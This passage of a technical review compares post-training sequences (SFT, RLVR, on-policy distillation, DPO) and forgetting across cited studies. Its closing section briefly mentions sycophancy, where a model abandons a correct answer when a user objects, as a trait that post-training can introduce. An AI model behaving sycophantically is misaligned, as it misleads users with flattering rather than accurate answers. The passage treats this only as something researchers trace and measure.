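Two of the experiments come close to swapping the order of RLVR and OPD. In one, RLVR raised the student's score to 38.5%, and 200 steps of OPD then lowered it to 28.4%. In the other, OPD came first, and the students finished between 38.5% and 43.1%, depending on which distillation checkpoint they started from. The swap is not exact, because the first stage always used one set of questions and the second stage another, but a gap of at least ten points is too large to be noise.

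Part of the explanation is that the tests count correct answers, which RLVR rewards and these OPD runs did not. A sequence that ends with RLVR therefore finishes by training on nearly what the tests measure.

That doesn't explain why the student's accuracy fell by ten points when it learned from a more accurate teacher. The reverse KL between student and teacher may help explain the drop. It was about 0.38 for the untrained student, 0.40 after RLVR, and between 0.10 and 0.14 after SFT on the teacher's solutions. RLVR had made the student almost as accurate as the teacher without making it write like the teacher. OPD then reduced the KL, as intended, but accuracy fell. Many tokens in a solution have little effect on whether it is right, so a small student may pick up its teacher's phrasing and lose methods that worked for it.

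A student with no preparation scored 29.2% after the same kind of distillation, close to the RLVR student's final score, so distillation seems to have erased nearly all of RLVR's gains. Strong students don't always lose this much. The released post-trained version of Qwen3-4B started at 39.6% and lost between 0.3 and 1.9 points, depending on the teacher.

### Preparing the student and the teacher

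A short period of SFT worked better as preparation for OPD. Acikgoz and colleagues trained the student on correct solutions written by the teacher, saved checkpoints along the way, and ran OPD from each one.

| Preparation | Before OPD | Best during OPD | After OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 33.6% | 29.2% |
| 25 steps of SFT | 30.7% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| 75 steps of SFT | 31.3% | 35.1% | 34.7% |
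| 150 steps of SFT | 33.4% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| 250 steps of SFT | 33.8% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| 348 steps of SFT | 33.9% | 35.2% | 34.5% |
| RLVR | 38.5% | – | 28.4% |

The benefit levels off between 75 and 150 steps, near the point where the SFT loss on held-out examples first stopped improving. But most of the accuracy in these runs came from SFT. The student was already at 33.4% after 150 steps of SFT, and OPD added only two points. SFT mainly changed how well the student kept its accuracy during a long distillation run.

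Stopping sooner also avoided the decline. Across nine runs with unprepared students and three teachers, average accuracy was 33.1% after 40 steps of OPD, 27.9% after 100 and 30.4% after 200. The result of comparing two orders can therefore depend heavily on when the researcher ends each stage.

The teacher can also go through an extra training stage before distillation. RLVR raised the 14-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy from 42.1% to about 57%, and students trained on its outputs peaked at up to 43.7%, compared with 33.6% for students of the original teacher. At their peaks, students closed roughly 60% of the gap between their own starting accuracy and their teacher's. SFT on the teacher's own correct solutions left the teacher's accuracy unchanged, and students of the SFT teacher gained almost nothing. This fits the idea that distillation passes on ability the teacher has gained elsewhere.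 It doesn't show that ability from RLVR is especially easy to pass on, because the experiment had no SFT teacher as accurate as the RLVR teacher.

The student finished at 43.8% with both the stronger teacher and the SFT warm-up, compared with 29.2% with neither. The stronger teacher alone gave 42.2% and the warm-up alone gave 35.3%, so the two gains overlap, and adding the warm-up to the stronger teacher raised the score by only 1.6 points.

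The rise from 29.2% to 43.8% overstates the recipe's benefit. The unprepared student peaked at 33.6% before declining, and its 29.2% seems to come from a run that cut off training responses at 4,096 tokens, while the prepared students were allowed up to 8,192. The recipe also needs a full RLVR run on a model more than three times the student's size. RLVR applied directly to the student reached 38.5% without a teacher, so it is a stronger baseline than the unprepared student.

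Adding more stages did not always help. In a smaller trial, Acikgoz and colleagues put a 1.7-billion-parameter student through four rounds of SFT and OPD. Even with the best schedule of teachers, the student scored 0.9 points lower on the seven tests than it did with a single OPD run. Many responses in the repeated runs hit the length limit, so this is weak evidence against adding stages.

They also looked for a way to predict which teacher would suit a student. For each token in the student's own responses, they checked whether the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. The share of such tokens often identified the best teacher when reverse KL did not. But in the main comparison it always picked the smallest teacher, so simply choosing the smallest teacher would have worked as well.

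### Starting reinforcement learning from SFT or distillation

Developers often use SFT to prepare a model for RLVR. Acikgoz and colleagues compared SFT on a teacher's solutions with OPD from the same teacher, using the same pool of questions. The SFT students began RLVR with slightly higher accuracy on average, but after 260 steps they had reached 33.4–36.8%, while the OPD students had reached 38.5–43.1%. The OPD group was still improving when training ended.

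The best result came from starting RLVR at the OPD checkpoint with the highest accuracy, step 50. Student models that lost accuracy by continuing OPD past that point finished RLVR at 38.5–40.8%, so RLVR recovered only part of the loss.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two smaller students:

| Student | SFT, then RLVR | OPD, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.4–36.8% | 38.5–43.1% |
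| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1–25.7% | 26.7–27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7–19.6% | 20.1–21.5% |

The two smaller OPD students also began RLVR with higher accuracy, so only the 4-billion-parameter comparison shows that equally accurate students can learn at different rates. The ranges cover different checkpoints, not repeated runs from a single checkpoint.

A likely reason for the difference is that OPD, like RLVR, trains a model on its own responses, so the student has already been trained to continue the kind of text that RLVR will train it to improve. But the SFT runs may also have been a weak baseline. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was one tenth of that in the warm-up experiment, and they used one solution per question, while OPD used four responses. The student that went straight to RLVR scored 38.5% on a different set of questions, higher than every student that had SFT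 first. The difference may therefore be due to SFT preparing the student poorly in this setting rather than OPD preparing it unusually well.

### Preference pairs before reinforcement learning

These experiments used small models and questions with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a larger project, provides evidence on a wider range of tasks and adds preference optimisation to the sequence. It describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which released their data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

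The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through three stages of post-training:

- SFT on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning generated by other models
- DPO on up to 200,000 preference pairs
- RLVR on about 105,000 prompts, covering mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat

A program can't check chat responses for correctness, so another language model scored them. The reinforcement learning algorithm was a version of GRPO without the KL penalty.

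The preference pairs came from a method called delta learning. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses, since the larger model's would usually be better. The idea is that a model can learn something useful from the difference between the two responses, even if the chosen one is no better than what it could write itself.

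Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT and trained it further in two ways. More SFT on the chosen responses from preference pairs lowered its average score on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, and all ten scores fell. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9, although three scores fell, including one for following precise instructions.

The harm from SFT is surprising because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averages 83.2 on the same tests. The team conjectures that Qwen3 32B's responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. Alternatively, SFT may have made the model copy everything about the new responses, including habits of style that were harmless in themselves but disrupted its existing abilities. DPO trains the model on how the chosen response differs from the rejected one, and the two Qwen models presumably share many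 of those habits.

Training on the same text helped with one objective and harmed with another. An account that treats SFT and preference optimisation as versions of one formula has to allow for this reversal, which came from the rejected responses and the weights on the updates.

The team then ran 1,000 steps of RLVR with and without DPO beforehand. The averages below cover the same ten tests, though the starting checkpoint was slightly different.

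| Earlier training | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The full sequence did best, but the table also contains some of the clearest evidence that the stages have separable effects. DPO alone added 2.6 points and RLVR alone added 1.8. If their effects were independent, the two stages together would add 4.4 points, but they added 4.0. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.4-point shortfall may be noise.

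Results on individual tests are less consistent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, RLVR lowered the SFT model's score from 45.8 to 42.7 but raised the DPO model's from 48.6 to 50.2. DPO slightly weakened the model's ability to follow precise instructions, and RLVR then brought both models to about the same level. Where RLVR didn't help, as in a test of general chat, the DPO model kept its lead. When RLVR trained a skill directly and there was plenty of room to improve, the model without DPO often caught up.

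Before RLVR, the DPO model also did better on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. On two sets of AIME competition problems, its advantage held for up to 32 attempts. DPO had therefore made some solutions easier to find, rather than only making the model choose its usual best answer more often. This gives RLVR more to reinforce, so a DPO stage can fill part of the role people usually assign to SFT.

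The experiment doesn't include RLVR followed by DPO, so it can show that DPO is useful before RLVR but not that this is the best order.

### A worse score can be a better start

The Olmo team made a separate model, Olmo 3 Instruct, that answers without a long chain of thought. While training it, Ettinger and colleagues found that improving both responses in a preference pair could make the pair less useful. When they updated an older data pipeline with stronger models, the average score after DPO was 55.4, compared with 55.5 with the old data. They then made sure to include responses from weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4. Mixing these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

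Another problem was that DPO taught the model to write more, because chosen responses were often much longer than rejected ones. The team removed chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model was more concise and did worse on mathematics after DPO. But after RLVR, it did better than the model trained without this limit, and training was more stable. The researchers suggest that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response during RLVR.

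The DPO checkpoint with the highest benchmark scores was the worse starting point for the next stage. The RLVR student that declined under distillation is a similar case. In both experiments, accuracy at the end of one stage poorly predicted the results of the next, so optimising each stage separately is risky.

The order of two SFT stages can also matter. One version of Instruct was trained from the base model and another from the Think model after its SFT stage. The version trained from Think averaged 47.8 on ten tests, compared with 44.5 for the other, and still gave short answers with no leftover reasoning text. Some of this gain may come from more training, because the Think model had already seen about 2.3 million examples.

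### How long SFT should last before reinforcement learning

SFT can give a model useful solutions to reinforce, but too much of it might make the model's answers too similar. If its answers to a question are nearly all the same, the model learns little from GRPO. Researchers often measure variety with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. For two possible next tokens, entropy is 0.69 if the model gives each a 50% probability and 0.13 if it gives them 97% and 3%.

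Some evidence supports this worry. Acikgoz and colleagues cite Aphale and Liu, who found that entropy before RLVR predicted the final result better than accuracy did. They also cite a study by Runze Liu and colleagues, in which too much SFT could reduce a model's capacity to learn from reinforcement learning.

But low entropy alone doesn't explain which models learn well. In the SFT and OPD comparison, some SFT students began RLVR with higher entropy than OPD students and still performed worse afterward. Olmo's DPO model had lower entropy than its SFT model but was the better starting point. A study of vision-language models by Jianxiong Shen, which Acikgoz and colleagues also cite, found that OPD left more entropy than SFT but didn't lead to better results after reinforcement learning.

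Average entropy over all tokens may be too crude a measure. A model can have very low entropy when completing a word and high entropy when selecting a method, and only the second helps it explore different solutions. Two models with the same average entropy can therefore differ greatly in entropy at the tokens that determine the method.

In the warm-up experiment, 75 to 150 steps of SFT were enough for one pair of models. Longer SFT neither helped much nor did serious harm, although entropy kept falling until about step 250. The next stage was OPD, so the same limit might not apply before RLVR. A developer can save several SFT checkpoints and try a short run of the next stage from each, which is more reliable than choosing a checkpoint by loss, entropy or accuracy alone.

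### Four skills in a row

Most of these experiments teach one broad skill at a time. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on four skills in turn: mathematics, answering questions with a search tool, serving customers of an online shop with up to fifteen tools, and following precise instructions. The mathematics and instruction stages used only reinforcement learning. The two stages with tools began with SFT on successful examples, because the base model hadn't learned the required format, and continued with reinforcement learning.

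The table shows one test for each skill after each stage.

| After training on | Mathematics | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's search before it had any training in search, and training on search did little harm to its mathematics. Training on the online shop then erased nearly all the gains in both. The damage varied by stage, so these results don't support a general claim that later training overwrites earlier training.

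The last stage, which trained the model to follow instructions, partly reversed the damage. The search score rose from 14.6 to 33.5 with no new training in search. Much of the skill must still have been in the weights after the online shop stage. Perhaps the model had stopped using the skill in the right format, and instruction training partly corrected this.

Wang and colleagues also trained a specialist in each skill directly from the base model. The search specialist scored 49.9, compared with 45.2 for the model that had learned mathematics first. The online shop specialist scored 33.2, compared with 34.0 for the model trained in sequence, and the instructions specialist scored 86.2, compared with 84.8. Earlier stages thus had a fairly small effect on how well the model learned the latest skill, much smaller than the effect of later stages on how well it kept earlier skills.

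The team did not try the four skills in other orders. The online shop stage may have been harmful because of its content, its SFT data or its position, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. SFT typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did, so it is a plausible cause of forgetting. But the search stage also began with SFT and left mathematical skill almost intact.

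A further training stage can recover lost skills, but how much it harms other skills depends on the method. OPD from the four earlier checkpoints raised the mathematics score from 10.2 to 21.3 and the search score from 33.5 to 45.2, while the online shop score fell by about two points and the instructions score hardly fell at all. SFT on solutions from the specialists raised mathematics and search slightly more, but lowered the instructions score from 84.8 to 53.6. Averaging the checkpoints' weights produced a model that scored lower than the OPD model on all four tests.

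The best overall result came from keeping some weights separate. Wang and colleagues first ran SFT on examples of all the skills, then used reinforcement learning to train small add-on modules for different tasks, with a router to choose among them. The model scored 21.0 in mathematics, 49.7 in search, 32.9 on the online shop and 85.0 on instructions, close to the specialists on most of these tests. The result supports the argument that conflicts between stages come largely from shared weights. It also means that developers can avoid some ordering problems by changing the model's structure instead of the training sequence.

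### Merging SFT and reinforcement learning

If stages interfere with each other, a developer could try to train with both objectives at once. Lv and colleagues tested this with an algorithm called hybrid post-training (HPT). Its loss for each question is

α × reinforcement learning loss + β × SFT loss

The algorithm samples eight answers to a question and checks how many are right. If a Qwen model gets all eight wrong, it learns only from a worked solution, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If at least one is right, it learns only from its own answers, through reinforcement learning. With Llama, the algorithm uses SFT when two or fewer answers are right.

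For Qwen, this rule sends a question to SFT when all eight attempts fail, which is one of the cases where GRPO would learn nothing. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a question, all eight attempts will fail 66% of the time, so SFT will handle that question in most rounds. Once the chance reaches 30%, eight failures happen only 6% of the time, and reinforcement learning usually handles the question instead.

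The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on two tests outside mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 29.6% |
| SFT | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| GRPO | 43.1% | 58.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| SRFT | 44.2% | 58.7% |
| LUFFY | 49.8% | 60.1% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 62.3% |

HPT scored 6.2 points higher in mathematics and 13 points higher on other tests than the usual sequence of SFT followed by GRPO. Lv and colleagues report that HPT also required much less computation. On the tests outside mathematics, the usual sequence did worse than GRPO alone, apparently because SFT had narrowed the model in a way that reinforcement learning on mathematics did not reverse.

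Merging alone was not enough, however. SRFT and LUFFY also train on demonstrations and the model's own answers together, and SRFT did slightly worse in mathematics than training in sequence. This result may be unfair to SRFT, because its code was not public and Lv's team had to write their own version. Yan and colleagues later reported that SRFT does not work in the HPT code, so they tested SRFT's official checkpoint instead.

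HPT also did better than SFT or GRPO alone on two other models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.2% with HPT, 5.9% with SFT and 9.6% with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 41.9% with HPT, 36.9% with SFT and 34.0% with GRPO. The main results for these models don't include SFT followed by GRPO, so the direct evidence that HPT beats that sequence comes from the 7-billion-parameter model.

The team also gave the 7-billion-parameter model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in three of the mathematics tests. GRPO alone did worse than the methods that included SFT, and HPT did best overall. Worked solutions may teach the model approaches it would rarely find by itself, while reinforcement learning may make the successful ones more reliable. The model needs both kinds of training, but they apparently don't have to be separate stages.

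Even so, HPT preserves much of the usual order. According to Yan and colleagues, SFT accounts for only 2% of its data near the end of training. Hard questions tend to start with SFT and switch to reinforcement learning as the model improves, with the timing varying by question. A conventional sequence switches every question at once, whether or not the model can already solve it. HPT's advantage may come from timing the switch better rather than from removing the distinction between the two kinds of training.

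HPT still needs a worked solution for every question the model might fail. The algorithm by Yan and colleagues, called FEST, tries to manage with 128 of them, chosen at random. Its loss adds a DPO term to the GRPO loss:

GRPO loss on questions with known answers + c × DPO loss on the 128 examples

In the DPO term, the worked solution is the chosen response and the model's latest attempt is the rejected one, even if that attempt is correct. As in ordinary DPO, the weight on each pair shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses, which helps stop the model from memorising such a small set of examples.

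Yan and colleagues tested FEST with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests. Using only 128 demonstrations, FEST outperformed earlier methods of combining demonstrations with RLVR when they were also limited to 128. It matched those methods when they used their full datasets, most of which contained about 46,000 examples.

Combining the terms requires careful tuning of the coefficient c, because DPO compares whole responses while GRPO adjusts individual tokens, so their gradients can differ greatly in size. The team's second version uses a GRPO step in place of the part of the DPO step that pushes the model away from its own attempts. This makes the updates easier to balance, but someone still has to decide how much the model should learn from demonstrations and how much from its own answers.

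## Experiments on what each method preserves and forgets

Most experiments on the order of stages measured the skills developers were trying to teach. Training can also change how a model performs on altered versions of a task or on unrelated tasks. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) studied altered tasks, and its title became a slogan for the difference between the two methods.

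### A card game with new rules

Chu's team used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can process images. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, a change explained in the prompt. In a navigation task, the model learns to give directions such as "north" and then has to use "left" and "right" instead. Two further tests keep the rules the same, but one changes the colour of the cards and the other changes the city.

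Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal computation, so the comparison is between more SFT and a switch to PPO.

| Altered test | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
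| Card game in images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped and SFT hurt in every row of the table. But the gains from reinforcement learning in the card game with new values were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. In the text version, reinforcement learning added 0.5 points with one check and 6.0 points with ten.

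The paper also found two limits on reinforcement learning that the slogan omits. Reinforcement learning failed completely without SFT beforehand, because the base model's output was rambling and the checker could find no answer to reward. It also failed to restore performance under the new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

### Prompts, data and stopping points

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to come more from the model ignoring its instructions than from losing its ability to navigate. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the commands. When the researchers kept the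 new names in the prompt but scored the answers using the old ones, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never varied in training.

Replacing the four commands in each training example with random words raised success with unseen command names to 84–92%. Harder puzzles also required examples with written-out reasoning. With both changes, SFT solved 40% of the hardest puzzles, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning runs were a weak baseline, since the Llama version solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles. The reasoning examples also came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task.

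The amount of data matters as well. SFT usually gets one correct solution per question, while reinforcement learning gets several attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per question scored lower than that. SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning when it had as many correct solutions as the reinforcement learning run had produced, about 39,000. Adding 98,000 incorrect solutions removed the remaining difference, perhaps because many of their steps were right. The best SFT model, trained on a mixture of 90% solutions from the reinforcement learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat reinforcement learning.

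SFT can therefore generalise as well as reinforcement learning, but here it did so mostly by copying what reinforcement learning had found. Some scores seem to measure answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2% and one SFT model scored 1.1%.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, attribute the forgetting to when SFT stops. In the card game, accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the old rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss but rarely beat the early peak. The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning data. Its average score on six tests outside mathematics was 55.3 at the best SFT checkpoint, 51.1 at the end of SFT and 54.6 after reinforcement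 learning. This comparison favors the early checkpoint, because the researchers picked it using the same scores. The final model was also better at mathematics, at 62.9 against 59.7, so full SFT followed by reinforcement learning still gave a good trade-off.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance outside the training subject dipped and then recovered during SFT on long written-out reasoning, so a researcher who stopped at the dip could wrongly conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. The outcome also depended on data quality and model strength, and weaker models copied the length of the reasoning more than its methods.

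### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how learning a new task affects a model's existing skills. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Aggressive training tends to teach more and erase more, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the existing skills almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty, whereas with SFT they declined as the new skill improved.

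Their explanation is that many policies can solve a task, and forgetting depends on how far the final policy is from the original. They measure this distance as KL(π₀ ‖ π) on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the original policy and π is the final one. A developer can compute it without testing old skills.

A closer test of the relationship between KL and forgetting used a small image network that had learned to recognize digits and clothes. The network was then trained on digits alone, and any answer with the same parity as the pictured digit counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The SFT examples used one arbitrary set of correct labels, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. Across both methods, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while measures of how much the weights had changed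 accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The most convincing test was an intervention on the SFT labels. The digit task is simple enough that the correct labelling closest to the starting network's own answers can be calculated. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it reweights responses the model already gives. Suppose that a model, when asked for Australia's capital, answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, "It's Canberra" 10% and "Sydney" 60%. The nearest policy that is always right keeps the three-to-one ratio between the correct responses, giving them 75% and 25%. Its divergence from the original model, KL(π ‖ π₀), is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. SFT on examples that all read "It's Canberra" leads to an equally accurate policy with a divergence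 of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the nearest policy. The proof assumes that any blend of two possible policies is also possible, which may not hold for a neural network. It also uses KL(π ‖ π₀) as the measure of distance, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the reverse, KL(π₀ ‖ π). The difference matters little in the digit experiment, where KL(π ‖ π₀) accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting.

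### A study of attention heads

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a result that seems to contradict this account. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. They then used a masking algorithm to find which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) the model's answers depended on. The original model relied on 297 heads, about half the total. The SFT model still relied on 52% of these, and the reinforcement learning model on 68%. The reinforcement learning model also kept more of its earlier skills, although its KL divergence from the original was larger.

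The conflict is less direct than it looks, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on tests of old skills, while the proposal in *RL's Razor* concerns KL on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have repaired some of the damage from SFT, as in the card game.

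The evidence about heads is also hard to interpret. The SFT model relied on 52% of the original 297 heads, barely more than the roughly 46% expected by chance, given that it relied on 46% of all its heads. Either SFT reorganised nearly everything, or the masking algorithm picks rather different heads each time. The algorithm also searched for heads involved in chemistry questions, which are part of the new task, so their survival provides little direct evidence about old skills. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a small KL on any set of prompts guarantees good retention.

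### When teacher and student don't match

If distance drives forgetting, SFT should cause less forgetting when its examples resemble what the student would have written itself. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every kind of test outside mathematics. Qwen also forgot a good deal but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The researchers attribute the difference to the similarity between the Qwen teacher and the Qwen student. That is plausible, but Gemma had already been post-trained and the Qwen base model had not, so Gemma also had more abilities to lose.

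Reinforcement learning caused forgetting too. After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests. Cheng and colleagues explain both results with a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose algebra and exhaustive search both solve the training problems, but the teacher always uses algebra. Reinforcement learning strengthens both strategies and keeps the model's original preference between them, while SFT strengthens only algebra. On a new task that requires search, the SFT model fails. But if search never works on the training problems, reinforcement learning also suppresses it, and both models fail on the new task.

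This explains the direction of the changes but not their size. The SFT runs used a learning rate fifty times that of the reinforcement learning runs, which may explain part of the difference in forgetting.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mismatch in wording alone can cause errors. In the proof, the model chooses the single response with the highest score, and each answer has several equivalent wordings. Suppose the model gives "no" a total of 60%, split evenly among three wordings, and "yes" 40%, with 30% on one wording and 5% on each of two others. It will answer "yes", because one wording of "yes" has 30% while each wording of "no" has 20%. SFT on answers from a teacher that favours one wording can create this imbalance and cause mistakes on an earlier task, even if the teacher is always right.

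Reinforcement learning causes no such mistakes in the same model, but only because the proof assumes a policy that starts with no preference among wordings. Real language models have such preferences, and the paper's update rule for reinforcement learning raises the score of a common correct wording faster than that of a rare one.

### Forgetting within reinforcement learning

A model can even forget problems from the dataset it is still training on. Under GRPO, a question the model always gets right stops affecting the weights, while other questions continue to change them. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of how the questions affecting the weights change over training. They saved the successful rollouts from a GRPO run and used SFT to train two copies of the starting model, one on the rollouts in their original order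 and the other on the same rollouts shuffled.

For each question, the team compared the model's final accuracy with its best accuracy at any checkpoint. The last column of the table, which covers three of their six settings, shows the average drop.

| Task and model | Order | Final accuracy | At least one of 64 attempts correct | Drop from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 23.2% | 51.9% | 7.9 |
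| | Shuffled | 26.0% | 59.4% | 3.6 |
| Code, Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 53.2% | 71.2% | 12.4 |
| | Shuffled | 57.0% | 77.6% | 4.3 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 51.0% | 79.6% | 9.5 |
| | Shuffled | 47.9% | 79.2% | 7.2 |

The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings and lower final accuracy in four. It also produced larger gains during training in all six, and for the logic puzzles those gains outweighed the forgetting. Each pair used the same text and objective, so apart from noise, the differences must come from order. But the experiment leaves out wrong answers, which GRPO makes less likely, so it doesn't measure everything a real run forgets.

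Shuffling isn't possible during real reinforcement learning, because later rollouts don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead mixed earlier successes back into training. In real runs, this reduced forgetting and gave similar or better final accuracy.

### Training on company documents

Models often lose much of their general ability after specialised SFT. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models fine-tuned for mathematics, code or nutrition with the original models. The fine-tuned models scored 33.2 points lower on general abilities on average. For example, one nutrition model estimated the carbohydrates in "Hello, world!". Putting the fine-tuned model's answer in the original model's prompt and having the original model write the final response recovered 94% of the lost performance, but this requires running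 two models.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, on the lab's internal documents. It then tried to repair the resulting specialist with OPD, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
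| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after OPD | 41% | 83% |

The chat responses in the mixture came from Qwen3-8B itself. Responses from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved the 8B model's chat ability less well, which also suggests that how closely the responses match the model's own can matter more than how strong the teacher is. No mixture fully preserved instruction following, and neither did LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights.

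OPD restored most of what the 70/30 model had lost. The model's score on the documents also rose by five points. The teacher had never seen the documents, so the model had probably already learned facts that it was failing to express. The lab reports this result only for a model that had fallen to 79%, so it is unclear whether OPD would also work on the one that had fallen to 45%.

### The objective or the source of the text

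Lambert stresses two differences between SFT and reinforcement learning: the source of the text and learning from bad responses. These differences usually occur together, but Shenfeld and colleagues separated them by training on chemistry questions with four objectives.

| | Good responses only | Good and bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
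| Responses from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to SFT on the model's own latest correct answers. It preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO's results were similar to SFT's. Retention therefore depended on the source of the training text, not on whether the method learned from bad responses. The experiment covered only one task and one small model, but it fits the wider evidence that SFT does much better on text close to the model's own. It is therefore more useful to group methods by whether their data is on-policy or off-policy than by whether they use SFT or reinforcement learning.

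A model can forget even when it trains on text it wrote itself. When Thinking Machines Lab used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own samples, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The lab thinks this is probably because each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour and so moves the weights a little. The dataset stays fixed, so the model is soon learning from an older version of itself. On-policy distillation (OPD) avoids this by sampling new text at every step and scoring it with a fixed teacher.

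Off-policy text can also protect a model from forgetting. The labels that caused the least forgetting in the digit experiment were fixed before training began, and the old successes that helped in reinforcement learning came from earlier checkpoints. How far the text is from what the model already does probably matters more than where the text came from. On-policy training keeps each update small without anyone measuring that distance, although many small updates can still add up to forgetting. A serious limitation is that a model trained only on its own attempts will almost never produce the facts in a company's private documents. Teaching it those facts requires off-policy text, and the model often needs some repair afterwards.

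## Tracing diversity, values and sycophancy to a training stage

Post-training also changes traits that nobody intended to teach. A model may give less varied answers, start taking sides on immigration, or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. To trace such a trait, researchers measure it at the checkpoint saved after each stage. If it changes sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, something in the stage between them probably caused the change.

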